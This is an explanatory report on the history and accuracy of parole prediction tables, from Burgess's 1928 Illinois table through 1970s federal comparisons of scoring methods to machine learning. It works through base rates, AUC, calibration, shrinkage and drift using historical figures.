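# A century of parole prediction: how risk scores held up, and what that means for AI scoring

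## What is a parole prediction table, and how is its accuracy judged?

Parole prediction uses records of past prisoners to estimate how likely a prisoner is to fail after early release. American sociologists developed it in the 1920s, and Illinois prisons have the longest early history with it, starting in 1933. The basic tool is the parole table, which its makers called an experience table. It shows the share of earlier parolees in each score range who violated parole. Schuessler (1955) pointed out in *Parole Prediction* that it works much like a life insurer's mortality table. The insurer counts deaths at each age and projects the rates forward, and the parole statistician does the same with violations at each score.

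A parole table is an early and very simple instrument. In this report, an instrument is any fixed procedure for turning facts about a person into a risk score, and an item is a fact that counts toward the score, such as age or work history.

### Parole and the indeterminate sentence

Parole is the release of a prisoner who has served part of a sentence, on condition that the prisoner accepts supervision and obeys certain rules. A parolee who breaks the rules can be sent back to prison. Parole does not forgive the offense, as a pardon does, but Ohlin (1951) found in *Selection for Parole* that the public, prisoners and even prison officials confused the two. Ohlin, a sociologist for the Illinois prison system, heard officials describe parole as giving a fellow a break.

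Parole boards got their power from the indeterminate sentence, in which the law or the court sets a minimum and a maximum term but not the release date. Administrators of the Australian penal colonies used a similar system in the early nineteenth century to make convicts work and behave. American reformers later combined it with the idea that prison should change people, and gave a board the job of judging when a prisoner had changed.

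A parole board could have very wide discretion. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, described a Minnesota man convicted of second-degree robbery, which carried a term of two to fifteen years. Deductions for good behavior reduced the limits to about one year and seven months at the low end and ten years and three months at the high end. That left the board a range of more than eight and a half years in which to decide when to release him and how long to supervise him afterward. Since 1911 the board had had a rule on what it would consider, including conduct in prison, earlier history, character and the nature of the crime, but Vold found no guidance on how much weight to give any of these.

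Illinois passed its first parole law in 1895 and replaced parole with a mandatory period of supervision in 1978 (Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority, *Parole and Mandatory Supervised Release in Illinois*). By the mid-1920s crime had been rising in the state, and many people believed that prisoners could buy their way out. On May 5, 1926, seven inmates at Joliet, the state's main penitentiary, killed the deputy warden, Peter Klein, in his office and escaped (Officer Down Memorial Page, *Deputy Warden Peter N. Klein*). Letters the police later found in the office did more damage to the parole system, because they showed that Klein and other prominent officials had been selling paroles for cash and political favors (Stevenson and Cox, 2026, *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*).

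Calls to abolish parole grew, and the governor appointed a commission of independent experts to study it. One member, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, studied why some men succeeded on parole and others failed. A statistical aid had a fairly clear appeal in that setting, because a score from a prisoner's file did not depend on whom he knew, and a second clerk could check it. It also addressed the complaint that boards were choosing badly. In *Underpinning Parole in Illinois*, an editorial on the state's decision to adopt Burgess's method, Gault (1933) attributed the main trouble with parole to the selection of men who could not cope with life outside.

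### Hart's proposal

The idea of a score was five years old when Burgess reported in 1928. In 1923 Sam B. Warner had published a study of 680 men from the Massachusetts Reformatory: 300 who had succeeded on parole, 300 who had violated it and 80 who had never been paroled. Warner compared the groups on some sixty items from the files and found that most of the differences were small. For example, the files described the father as a man of good character for 62% of the successes and 57% of the violators. Warner concluded that, apart from the psychiatrist's report, the items the board was ignoring would not help it.

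Within months, the sociologist Hornell Hart replied that Warner had never tested which of the differences could be due to chance. None of the 300 successful men had reported a mother who had been arrested or jailed, while 4% of the violators, about twelve men, had. Hart showed that chance could not plausibly explain even so small a gap.

Hart then argued that items too weak to be useful alone could be strong together, and that a board should add them into one score and look up how earlier men with that score had behaved. In Hart's illustration, which Vold quotes, a man with 93 points belongs to a group in which 19% had violated parole, and a man with 21 points belongs to a group in which 80% had. Hart thought the reformatory could halve its violation rate by properly using data it already held.

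### How Burgess scored a prisoner

Burgess carried out the plan using the official files of 3,000 men on parole, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons. He sorted the men by 21 items, including the type of offense, the number of associates in the crime, criminal record, work record, marital status, age, intelligence rating, neighborhood, nationality and a "social type" such as hobo, gangster or farm boy.

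Almost all the items in Burgess's table were settled by the time a man entered prison. Stevenson and Cox note that only his record of punishments inside could count as a sign of reform, and they conclude that the score sorted men by a supposedly fixed tendency to crime. That seems right about the items, whatever Burgess intended. It also means that the table could help a board decide whether to release someone but was little help in deciding when.

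The scoring took only arithmetic. For each of 21 items, Burgess divided the men into categories and worked out the violation rate in each. A man got one point for every item on which his category's rate was below the prison average. Scores could run from 0 to 21, and a higher score meant a lower risk of violation.

Work record is an example. The average violation rate at Joliet was 28.4%. Men with a record of regular work violated at 12.2% and men with irregular work at 24.3%. Both rates were below the average, so both groups got a point, although one group violated about twice as often as the other. Men with only casual work (30.3%) or no work record (44.4%) got none. A category could also earn a point at one prison and not at another. At Menard, men with no work record violated at 25.0% against an average of 26.5%, so by the same rule they got a point. *American Studies in the Prediction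 of Recidivism* (Monachesi, 1950) prints the figures for all three prisons.

Critics quickly objected to giving every item equal weight, and Monachesi added that items such as work history, social type and intelligence may overlap and so count one underlying trait several times.

Burgess then grouped the scores into bands and worked out the violation rate in each. The table below shows the results for the 1,000 Joliet men. The last column is calculated from his percentages.

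| Points | Men | Minor violations | Major violations | All violations | Number who violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 1 |
| 14–15 | 140 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3 |
| 13 | 91 | 5.5% | 3.3% | 8.8% | 8 |
| 12 | 106 | 7.0% | 8.1% | 15.1% | 16 |
| 11 | 110 | 13.6% | 9.1% | 22.7% | 25 |
| 10 | 88 | 19.3% | 14.8% | 34.1% | 30 |
| 7–9 | 287 | 15.0% | 28.9% | 43.9% | 126 |
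| 5–6 | 85 | 23.4% | 43.7% | 67.1% | 57 |
| 2–4 | 25 | 12.0% | 64.0% | 76.0% | 19 |

To use the table, a clerk scores a new applicant on the same 21 items and finds the row for that score. An applicant with 15 points has a 2.2% risk, assuming parole still works as it did when Burgess collected the files.

The violation rate rises with each band from best to worst, and the rate of major violations rises from zero to 64%. This pattern was what convinced people. But the rates include only violations that were officially recorded during parole. Vold pointed out that some men offended without being caught, and that others completed parole successfully but later returned to crime. He also doubted that anyone else could sort 1,000 men into Burgess's categories the same way, since one man could be a hobo, a drunkard and a gangster at once.

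### Counting errors

Burgess did not report the standard measures of accuracy, but all of them can be calculated from this table. The values that follow are calculated from his published figures.

The base rate is the share of the whole group for whom the predicted outcome occurs. At Joliet, 285 of the 1,000 men violated parole, or 28.5% (the prison's official figure was 28.4% because of rounding). The base rate depends heavily on what counts as failure and how long the men are followed. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck of Harvard followed men from the Massachusetts Reformatory for five years after their parole had ended and classed 63.3% as total failures. The gap has more than one cause, since the men and the state were different, but a longer and more thorough search for failures surely accounts for part of it.

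One way to judge a prediction table is to compare its errors with those made using the base rate alone. Anyone who predicted success for every Joliet man would be wrong 285 times in 1,000. With the table, a forecaster makes the fewest errors by predicting failure only in the two worst bands, where more than half the men failed. Of the 110 men in those bands, 76 violated and 34 did not. The forecaster therefore makes 34 errors there and misses the other 209 violators, for a total of 243. The table removes 42 of the 285 errors, or about 15%.

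Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan proposed this calculation as a general measure in 1949 and called it the index of predictive efficiency. It is the percentage by which a table reduces errors compared with a blanket prediction from the base rate. Schuessler reports that when they applied it to 22 published tables, the average reduction was 16%, so Burgess's first table was about typical. He explains that most candidates fell into bands where the violation rate was close to the average, and few had a risk near zero or certainty. He attributes this to the items, which did not separate violators sharply enough from the rest.

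The index is also limited because it treats all errors as equally bad. A board may care more about releasing a man who goes on to violate parole than about holding one who would have done well, or the reverse. The next table shows what happens to the same 1,000 men as a board refuses parole to more of them.

| Board refuses | Men refused | Refused men who would have succeeded | Violators released | Total errors | Violation rate among men released |
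|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 285 | 285 | 28.5% |
| Scores of 6 or less | 110 | 34 | 209 | 243 | 23.5% |
| Scores of 9 or less | 397 | 195 | 83 | 278 | 13.8% |
| Scores of 10 or less | 485 | 253 | 53 | 306 | 10.3% |

The third row shows the policy that would cut violations in half, as Hart promised. At least for these men, the board would have to keep 397 of them in prison to do it, including 195 who would have completed parole. This policy makes only slightly fewer total errors than using no table, though a board facing newspaper criticism might still prefer it.

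### Ranking people

Discrimination is how well a score ranks people who fail on parole as riskier than those who succeed. The term does not refer to unfair treatment here. Unlike counting errors, measuring discrimination does not require a cut-off. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who failed scored as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

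Pairing each of the 285 Joliet violators with each of the 715 other men gives 203,775 pairs. The violator is in the riskier band in 72% of the pairs and in the safer band in 14%. The two men share a band in the other 14%. By convention, these ties count as half, so the AUC is about 0.79.

That sounds much more impressive than a 15% cut in errors, but both figures describe the same table. The AUC counts every correctly ordered pair, including pairs in which neither man was likely to fail. Ranking a man with a 2% risk below a man with a 23% risk raises the AUC, but it doesn't change the number of errors, because the forecaster predicts success for both.

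A table can rank men well and still leave a parole board uncertain about most of them, as the band from 7 to 9 points shows. It is the largest band, with 287 men, and it holds 126 of the 285 violators. Its violation rate of 43.9% is well above average, so the ranking is informative, but the scores don't separate the 161 men who succeeded from the 126 who did not. Adding the bands at 10, 11 and 12 points gives 591 men with risks between 15% and 44%, who will probably succeed but for whom violation is still quite possible. The table is close to decisive only at the ends. The 299 men with 13 points or more included 12 violators, whereas a random 299 would have included about 85.

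Burgess accepted the point. He and the criminologist Thorsten Sellin wrote in their introduction to Ohlin's book that the method predicts for a group of cases and not for each individual. They wanted boards to combine it with close study of the person.

### Getting the rates right

A parole board also needs the predicted rates to be accurate. A table is well calibrated if its predicted rates match the observed rates, so that about 34 in 100 people given a 34% risk do fail. A score can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the next 1,000 men from Joliet had the same spread of scores but violated parole half as often in every band. The bands would keep the same order, and the AUC would fall only to about 0.74. But every rate in the table would be double the true rate, so a board relying on it would expect 285 violations and see about 142. The index of predictive efficiency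 would drop to zero, because even the worst band would fail only 38% of the time and a forecaster could do no better than predict success for everybody.

Early reports of accuracy often left it unclear which of these qualities they described. Gault's editorial reported that informal use of prediction in Minnesota had an error of only 2%. That figure presumably compared the total number of violations expected with the total that occurred, which is a loose check of calibration and does not measure whether individual men were placed in the right risk bands. Burgess's table, at its best cut-off, misclassified 24% of individual men.

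Burgess's table was perfectly calibrated on his own 1,000 men only because its predicted rates were the rates observed in those men. They were the construction sample, the cases used to build the instrument. An instrument looks more accurate on its construction sample than on new cases, because part of any pattern in the sample is due to chance. If a category contains 25 men whose true risk is exactly average, about 28%, chance alone will often make their observed rate as low as 19% or as high as 37%. Under Burgess's rule, a low rate gives every later man in that category an undeserved point. Chance also affects the table's bottom band, which contains 25 men. If three of its 19 violators had not violated parole, its rate would have been 64% instead of 76%.

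Shrinkage is the loss of accuracy between the construction sample and new cases. Burgess limited it by keeping all 21 items and weighting them equally, since a method that picks the best items and tunes their weights has more opportunities to fit chance patterns in the sample. He did not eliminate it, because he used the outcomes of these same men to decide which categories earned a point. The figures of 0.79 and 15% are therefore probably somewhat better than the table's results would have been for other parolees.

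The remedy is validation, which means testing an instrument on cases not used to build it. Repeating the test later on newer cases is called revalidation. Vold did an early version of validation by dividing 1,192 Minnesota parolees at random into two halves and comparing the violation rates at each score. The rates differed somewhat between the halves, as expected from chance. A random split can reveal chance patterns in the construction sample, but it cannot show whether a table will fit later years, because both halves went on parole in the same years, under the same board and in the same economy. Illinois researchers who checked their tables against later parolees got much less reassuring results.

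## Did the first tables hold up on later parolees?

Illinois began to use parole tables routinely in 1933, five years after Burgess published the first one. Each of its major prisons had a sociologist-actuary, who interviewed parole applicants before their hearings, scored them and told the parole board the violation rate for men with the same score. Gault wrote that year that New Jersey had also adopted prediction, but two decades later Schuessler knew of no state except Illinois that used it continuously. Most of the evidence on how well the early tables worked on later parolees therefore comes from Illinois.

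### What the parole board saw

Ohlin's 1951 manual for parole boards reproduces one of these reports, with the applicant's name disguised. He was in his forties and had served twenty years of a life sentence for murder. In 1921 he and two friends had tried to rob a filling station, and the attendant died of a gunshot wound. Ohlin's scoring rule added a point for each item in a man's favor and subtracted one for each item against him. This man had five points in his favor and none against, which put him in the best band, where 3% had violated parole. The rest of the report described his steady work on the prison farm, the monthly visits from his mother and sister, and the railroad job waiting for him. The board paroled him in 1943, and he completed three years without trouble.

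Burgess (1936) reported in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* that the board considered the score along with a psychiatrist's report, a criminal history from the Chicago Crime Commission, a parole officer's report on the man's job and home, and the hearing. Parole officers also received the predicted rate, and Burgess thought their job was to prevent the predicted failures, which would make the table look wrong to the extent that they succeeded.

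In 1936 the state had a different table for each of three prisons. Joliet still used Burgess's 1928 table, which had nine bands and rates up to 76%. Pontiac's table covered 3,000 men in twelve bands and Menard's covered 2,772 men in eighteen, and the rates in both ran from 1% to 99%. The extreme rates that make these two tables look much sharper than Joliet's were probably due in part to chance, because Menard's eighteen bands held an average of only 154 men each, and surely far fewer at the ends.

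A new table followed in 1938, after the state's actuaries had scored about 9,000 men, paroled between 1925 and 1935, on 27 items. *Parole Prediction Variables and the Time Factor in Violations by Burglars* (Hakeem, 1944) reports that the actuaries were counting race as an item in the 1940s. The next table, which covered men paroled from 1940 to 1945, came into use shortly before Ohlin's manual appeared. The 1938 table therefore seems to have served for about twelve years, until its newest cases were about fifteen years old.

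### An early sign in the violation counts

In September 1936 Burgess told the American Prison Association that the tables had worked in practice, but his figures were the first sign that the rates were out of date. At one prison, more than 1,000 men paroled under the board then in office had violated 24.4% less often than predicted. At another, violations were 40% below the prediction. Part of that 40% gap arose because the board was choosing better risks. When Burgess recalculated the prediction for the mix of scores among the men released, violations were still 18.8% below it.

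These percentages imply that for every 100 violations originally predicted, better selection reduced the expected number to about 74, and about 60 occurred. The gap between 74 and 60 is a calibration error, meaning that men violated parole less often than earlier men with the same score.

Burgess credited this to more effective supervision and a more efficient justice system, and he may have been right. Either way, the predicted rates were too high after only three years of routine use. Some of the gap may have been due to violations that had not happened yet. Parole in Illinois lasted three years on average and could run to five, so many of these men must still have been on parole when he spoke.

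### Five tests on later cases

Between 1931 and 1954, at least five researchers tested a table on people who entered parole or probation later than the people it was built from. Monachesi and Schuessler between them describe the five tests, one of which Monachesi ran on juveniles on probation.

| Test | Construction sample | Later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vold, 1931 | 542 men paroled from the Minnesota State Prison, 1922–27 | 282 men paroled from the same prison, 1927–29 |
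| Sanders, 1935 | 5,683 federal prisoners released July 1933 to June 1934 | 2,838 federal prisoners released July to December 1934 |
| Monachesi, 1945 | 896 Minnesota juveniles put on probation, 1923–25 | 120 juveniles put on probation, 1939–40 |
| Hakeem, 1948 | 9,729 Illinois parolees, 1925–35 | 1,108 parolees from one Illinois prison, 1939–40 |
| Ohlin, 1954 | Illinois parolees, 1925–35 | 8,013 Illinois parolees, 1936–44 |

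In the first two tests, the later cases came almost immediately after the original ones. Vold's table predicted 57 violations among his 282 men, and 63 occurred. Vold concluded that prediction had worked to within about 2%, which is very likely the figure that reached Gault's editorial. But a close total is only a loose check on the scores. Applying the earlier violation rate of 24.7% to all 282 men, without using the scores, would have predicted 70 violations, an error of seven instead of six.

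Barkev Sanders compared violation rates across the risk bands. Among the federal prisoners whose records he used to build his table, the rates rose regularly from the best band to the worst, as they nearly always do in a construction sample. Among prisoners released in the next six months, the rates were erratic, and significance tests could not rule out chance as the source of any pattern. This is the most damaging of the five results because it concerns ranking. A researcher can correct rates that are all too high, but a table that puts the bands in the wrong order is of no use.

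Social change seems unlikely to have done this within months. Sanders had picked the best items from his first sample, which tends to make a table predict less well on new parolees, although a sample of more than 5,000 should have limited this. The short follow-up may matter more. He published in 1935, so the second group had been free for eighteen months at most. With few violations on record, the rates in the smaller bands would have varied a lot by chance.

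In the other three tests, the construction samples were older. Monachesi's table held up for juveniles with very high or very low scores, but it predicted too few violations for those in the middle. In one middle band, it predicted that 26.7% would violate probation, and 34.7% did. In the next, it predicted 17.6%, and 29.0% did. Monachesi drew no firm conclusion from 120 cases, and chance could well produce errors this large in such small bands.

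Hakeem tested the 1938 Illinois table on men paroled only a year or two after it appeared. Their violation rates were consistently lower than predicted. Schuessler reports an average difference of about 13% but doesn't say whether this means percentage points or a share of the predicted rate. Percentage points seems more likely, because the violation rate for the years the table was based on was 44%, and 13% of that is less than six points, whereas Ohlin found that the overall rate dropped by about fifteen points.

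Hakeem then lowered the predictions to allow for the fall in the overall rate, found a close match, and concluded that "the prediction table has been validated in this instance." That is a fair claim about the ordering of the bands, but it is weak evidence of the table's value to a board in 1939, because Hakeem made the correction when he already knew how often the new men had violated.

Ohlin and Duncan applied their index of predictive efficiency to the follow-ups by Hakeem and Monachesi. In both cases, a forecaster would have made fewer errors by ignoring the table and using the overall violation rate. This can happen even when a table ranks men correctly. In the example where Joliet men violate half as often in every band, a forecaster using the old rates would still predict failure for the two worst bands and make about 176 errors, while one who predicted success for everybody would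 make about 142.

The wartime test of a table by Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck had a better result but an even weaker design. The table used five items, including age at first job and the parents' education, to predict how former delinquents would behave in the armed forces. Researchers scored 200 such soldiers in an army rehabilitation center, and the table correctly indicated misconduct for about 85%. But all 200 were there because they had committed military offenses, so predicting misconduct for everyone would have been right every time. The test also could not show how many well-behaved soldiers the table would have wrongly marked as bad risks.

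### The rates fell but the order held

Ohlin's test was the largest. His research covered 17,097 men paroled from Joliet and Menard over twenty years. The violation rate averaged 44% for men paroled from 1925 through 1935 and 29% for those paroled from 1936 through 1944. The highest rate for a single year was 57% in 1926, and the lowest was 26% in 1943.

The rates fell by a similar proportion in nearly all the score bands, about a third judging from these averages. A band at 60% would fall to about 40%, and a band at 15% to about 10%. Men with bad scores were still worse risks than men with good scores, but almost every predicted rate was now too high.

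Boards that relied on out-of-date rates could keep men in prison who would probably have succeeded on parole. Ohlin compared the rates to traffic signals and told boards to take special care with any band whose failure rate was above 50%. With out-of-date rates, that warning would apply to a band whose true failure rate was 40%.

Ohlin thought that more than the men had changed. War and depression had altered the supply of jobs for parolees. The board's policies, prisoners' preparation for release and the quality of supervision had also changed. Statisticians now call this drift, which can mean a change in the people scored, in how officials record outcomes, or in the link between items and outcomes.

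The recording of outcomes changed. Illinois counted a man as a violator if the authorities issued a warrant for his return, either for a new crime or for breaking the parole rules. In the tables for men paroled in the 1920s and early 1930s, new crimes were the more common reason for a warrant in the worse bands. In the 1940–1945 table, rule-breaking was more common in every band, and it accounted for ten of the twelve violations in the worst band. Ohlin thought the authorities had become more concerned about repeated rule-breaking as a warning sign. Total violations were falling over the same period, so returns for new crimes in the worse bands must have fallen faster.

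A warrant also depended on the parole officer. Hakeem noted that some officers sent men back more readily than others, but thought these differences probably canceled out. That may be true within one period, but if officers as a group became stricter or more lenient over the years, that change would not cancel out.

The tables may have contributed to the fall. A study Burgess published in 1937 concluded that they had helped the board choose better risks, and that better selection was a major reason for the decline. This could explain a lower overall violation rate, but it does not easily explain why men with the same score violated less often, unless the board was also using other information to pick the better men within each band.

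There are also signs that violation rates fell somewhat unevenly. In Burgess's 1936 figures, violations among poor and bad risks were 34.2% below the prediction, compared with 18.8% for all the men. Ohlin found that the violation rate of men with three or more felony convictions fell by as much as 55% from one period to another, while the rate for men with little or no record changed least. One correction can fix the whole table if all the rates fall in the same proportion, but if a long criminal record becomes a weaker sign of future failure, the table also becomes worse at ranking men by risk.

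### Updating the rates every year

Ohlin's answer was to recalibrate the table each year, updating the predicted rates while keeping the same items and ranking. But parole could last five years, so complete results existed only for men released about five years earlier, and a table built from those results might describe conditions that no longer held.

He got around this by comparing, for each score band, the total number of violations over the whole parole period with the number in the first year. The ratio changed very slowly from one year's parolees to the next, even though the number of violations was falling, so first-year results could be used to estimate final ones.

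Hakeem's study of burglars gives an idea of how early most violations came. He recorded how long 863 white burglars who were paroled between 1925 and 1935 lasted before violating parole. The last column below is a running total of the percentages in his count.

| Months on parole before violation | Men | Share who had violated by then |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 | 277 | 32% |
| 6–10 | 170 | 52% |
| 11–15 | 107 | 64% |
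| 16–20 | 78 | 73% |
| 21–25 | 61 | 80% |
| 26–35 | 86 | 90% |
| 36 or more | 84 | 100% |

About half the violations came within ten months and nearly two-thirds within fifteen. More than half therefore came in the first year, but a board that treated first-year rates as final would badly underestimate the risk.

An invented example shows how the adjustment works. Suppose results are complete for the older parolees in one band, and 60% of their violations came in the first year. Their total violations are then about 1.67 times their first-year violations. If 24 of 200 recently paroled men in the same band (12%) violate in their first year, the actuary multiplies 24 by 1.67 to get 40 expected violations over the whole parole period. The actuary enters 20% in the table for that band, even though most of the 200 men are still on parole.

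The actuary repeats this for every band. At the end of each year, the newest group with a full first year of results enters the sample and the oldest group drops out, so the table lags about one year behind current releases instead of five. In Ohlin's trials, the estimated final rates for the bands differed from the actual rates by an average of 2 percentage points, a difference that chance alone could explain. He thought a state would need at least 1,000 past cases to start such a system, and he preferred local cases because he had rejected using one table for all states. Illinois was then setting up punched-card records to make the adjustment annually.

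The board could also use the updated rates to check its own policy. By adding up the predicted violations for everyone it had paroled in the past twelve months, it could estimate the group's violation rate to within about two percentage points. If the estimate was too high, the board could be more careful with the next cases.

Each band needs its own ratio because higher-risk parolees tend to violate sooner. Hakeem found that burglars with long criminal records violated earlier than first offenders, and that men who went to Chicago or other densely populated places violated earlier than those who went to sparsely populated ones. These associations were weak, and 17 of the 23 items he tested had no significant relation to timing. Still, using one ratio for all bands would probably make the rates slightly too high for the highest-risk bands and slightly too low for the lowest-risk ones.

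The method also depends on the timing of violations staying much the same. Suppose that, in the invented band, parole officers become stricter with new releases, so that 75% of violations come in the first year instead of 60%. If the final rate is still 20 in 100, 15 in 100 will now fail in the first year, and the old ratio will give a prediction of 25. The table would show a rise in risk when only the timing had changed. Ohlin's ratios had moved slowly, and an actuary could update them as older groups finished parole, but the correction would come years late.

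A table with accurate rates could still do little to reduce prediction errors. Schuessler warned that revising a table every year did not guarantee fewer errors than using the overall rate, and the counts for Ohlin's 1940–1945 table support this. Of its 4,941 men, 1,392 violated parole, so predicting success for everyone would be wrong 1,392 times. Only the two worst bands had violation rates above 50%, and 118 of their 207 men violated. Predicting failure for those men and success for everyone else would reduce the errors by 29, or about 2%.

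Burgess's first table had removed about 15%, and its AUC was about 0.79, against about 0.68 for the 1940–1945 table. The two tables used different items and covered men from different decades, so we cannot tell from this comparison why the newer one did worse. Part of the reason is that fewer men were violating parole, which left few bands where failure was more likely than success. Ohlin expected better items to improve accuracy the most, and refinements to the statistical methods to improve it much less.

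## Do more items and better mathematics make the predictions more accurate?

Ohlin expected little from better statistics, which put him on one side of a dispute that began in 1930. That year Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck published a prediction table from their follow-up of men from the Massachusetts Reformatory. It used only seven items, six about a man's life before the reformatory and one about his time inside. Unlike Burgess, the Gluecks gave more weight to the items that best separated successes from failures.

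Burgess gave men with regular work and men with irregular work one point each. Under the Gluecks' method, a clerk would instead add the violation rate for the man's own group to his score, which in Burgess's Joliet figures was 12.2 for regular work, 24.3 for irregular work and 44.4 for no work record. The clerk would do the same for every other item, and a high total would mean a high risk.

This method keeps information that Burgess threw away, but that made little difference to the scores when Vold tried both methods on the same Minnesota parolees in 1931. Using the 17 items most closely related to how the men had done on parole, he found a correlation of 0.92 between the two scores. (A correlation of 0 means that two sets of numbers are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.) Scores that agree so closely put most men in nearly the same order, so neither method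 could rank them much better than the other.

### Why equal weights do well on new cases

Weighting items by their estimated effects can rank men in the wrong order when the sample is small. Suppose that three items each raise a man's risk by 10 percentage points, and that a researcher estimates their effects from 200 past parolees, half of whom have each item. With so few men, chance can easily push an estimate six points too high or too low. If the estimates come out at 16, 10 and 4, the weighted score gives 16 points to a man who has only the first item and 14 to a man who has the other two, even though the second man's risk is actually 10 points higher. A score that counts items gives them one point and two points, which is the right order.

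Equal weights would lose some accuracy if the true effects were 16, 10 and 4, because they would treat the strongest item and the weakest alike. Whether they would lose more than estimated weights lose to chance errors depends mostly on the number of cases. With 20,000 parolees instead of 200, the estimates would usually be within a point of the true effects, and the researcher might as well use them.

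Researchers working for the US Parole Commission ran into this problem in the 1970s. In *Supplement To Classification for Parole Decision Policy*, Gottfredson, Cosgrove and colleagues (1977) split 1,223 men from federal prisons at random into two groups, built four scores on one group and tested them on the other. Three scores were simple counts, except that the nine-item one gave up to two points each for two of its items. The fourth used regression, which finds the weights that best fit the group used to build the score. The table gives each score's correlation with success on parole.

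| Score | 607 men used to build it | 616 other men |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 28 items | 0.308 | 0.295 |
| Count of 11 items | 0.264 | 0.255 |
| Count of 9 items | 0.282 | 0.253 |
| Regression on 9 items | 0.354 | 0.220 |

The regression score was the best of the four on the men used to build it and the worst on the other men. Its correlation fell by 38%, while that of the 28-item count fell by 4%. The researchers had started with 67 candidate items and kept the nine that seemed to add most, and with that many candidates, some could easily have looked useful by chance. Drift cannot explain the drop, because the men were split at random.

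They then fitted the same nine items to the second group to see which weights had changed. In the first group, the estimated chance of success was 17 percentage points higher for men who had not come to prison for violating an earlier mandatory release. In the second group, it was 3 points lower. Only about 52 of the first 607 men were mandatory release violators, so a few different outcomes could have changed that weight a lot. The weight for finishing twelfth grade fell from 9 points to 1, while the weight for the longest time a man had stayed free rose from 9 to 10.

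Mistakes in the files make the problem worse. Gottfredson and Gottfredson (1979) point out in *Screening for Risk* that weighted scores tend to depend heavily on a few items, so one wrong entry can change the prediction a lot. The regression score above gave 17 of its 100 points to the item on how a man was committed. A clerk's mistake on that item would change the man's score by 17 points, but by only one point out of 28 on the longest count.

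Equal weights also have a drawback, because they don't correct for the overlap that Monachesi noticed. A man with a long record may lose points for his convictions, his prison terms and his revoked paroles, which partly measure the same thing.

### Six methods on the same parolees

*Screening for Risk* was the most careful comparison of scoring methods of its time. Stephen and Don Gottfredson, two criminologists, used six methods to build scores from data on 2,382 people who left federal prisons in 1970, then tested the scores on about 1,100 people who left in the first half of 1972. Failures included people who returned to prison, absconded or received a new sentence of at least 60 days.

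Two of the methods were regression and Burgess's count. A third, predictive attribute analysis, was an early decision tree. It split everybody on the item most closely related to success, then split each group again in the same way. It split first on the longest time a person had stayed free since first being locked up. Of those who had stayed free for more than three years or were in prison for the first time, 74.6% succeeded, compared with 49.0% of the others.

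Association analysis also built a tree, but it split on whichever item was most closely related to the other items and ignored how people had done after release. Of the last two methods, one combined these two trees and the other modeled how combinations of items change the odds of success. Here are the correlations for regression and the two basic trees.

| Method | 1970 releases, used to build it | 1972 releases |
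|---|---|---|
| Regression, 11 items | 0.373 | 0.357 |
| Regression, 8 items | 0.369 | 0.358 |
| Predictive attribute analysis, 29 items to choose from | 0.351 | 0.342 |
| Predictive attribute analysis, 19 items to choose from | 0.350 | 0.327 |
| Predictive attribute analysis, 19 items, with extra splits | 0.364 | 0.330 |
| Association analysis, 8 final groups | 0.299 | 0.279 |
| Association analysis, 5 final groups | 0.296 | 0.259 |

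All the methods predicted somewhat less accurately for the later releases. Of the three predictive trees, the one with extra splits fit the 1970 sample best, but the simplest predicted better in 1972. Predictions for the small groups at the ends of a tree are especially likely to lose accuracy in a new sample. In one tree, the lowest-risk group had short records and late first convictions and had planned to live with a wife or children. Only 6.9% of them failed in the 1970 sample, but 15.4% of people with the same characteristics failed in the 1972 sample.

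Regression did well here, although it had done badly in the 1977 test. The most likely reason is that the Gottfredsons had almost four times as many cases for estimating the weights, as we would expect from the invented example. Regression and the better trees differed little on the later cases, but the method that ignored outcomes was clearly worse, so the choice of method mattered somewhat. The simplest predictive tree had an AUC of about 0.71 in 1970 and 0.70 in 1972.

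The Gottfredsons also repeated the comparison with varying amounts of error in the data and concluded that no method had a clear advantage. A later review, *Accuracy of Prediction Models* (Gottfredson and Gottfredson), called this disappointing and listed several earlier comparisons with the same result. It put much of the blame on poor measurement, both of the items and of what counted as failure. *Improved Techniques for Assessing the Accuracy of Recidivism Prediction Scales* (Cohen and Zimmerman, 1990) also argued that poor measurement was holding back major advances, although it expected the statistics to keep improving a little.

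### How many items are enough

Ohlin found that 12 items did as well as Burgess's 21. In 1954, Bernard Kirby built a table with weights from least squares, the method behind ordinary regression, but this improved the predictions only slightly.

In the 1979 regressions, each added group of items improved the predictions less than the one before. Type of offense and type of admission gave a correlation of 0.196 in the construction sample. Adding three items on criminal history raised it to 0.335, two on social history (opiate use and living arrangements) raised it to 0.356, and punishment in prison raised it to 0.369. Three more items, on employment and schooling, made no difference on the 1972 releases. The gains shrank because most items in a prison file describe the same few things, such as how early and how often a person got into trouble, so each new item repeats part of what is already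 in the score.

Extra items sometimes help, though. In the 1977 test, the count of 28 items kept a correlation of 0.295 on new men, compared with 0.255 for 11 items and 0.253 for nine. The advantage is modest, and equal weights probably contributed to it, because chance errors in many small items tend to cancel out. A parole board would have to decide whether it was worth the time to collect and check 17 more facts about every applicant.

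### What machine learning adds

Machine-learning methods are partly an attempt to keep the flexibility of the 1970s trees while reducing their tendency to fit chance patterns. A random forest grows hundreds of trees, each on a different random sample of the cases and items, and averages their predictions, so a chance split in one tree has little effect on the result. Philadelphia's probation department adopted random forests in the late 2000s to sort people by their risk of a serious new offense.

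The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, held an open contest in 2021 to forecast which parolees would reoffend. It judged accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the parolee reoffends and 0 if he doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.49 (0.7 squared) if the parolee reoffends and 0.09 (0.3 squared) if he doesn't. If 30% of parolees reoffend, giving every parolee a 30% risk scores 0.21, so a contestant would have to score below that to show any skill.

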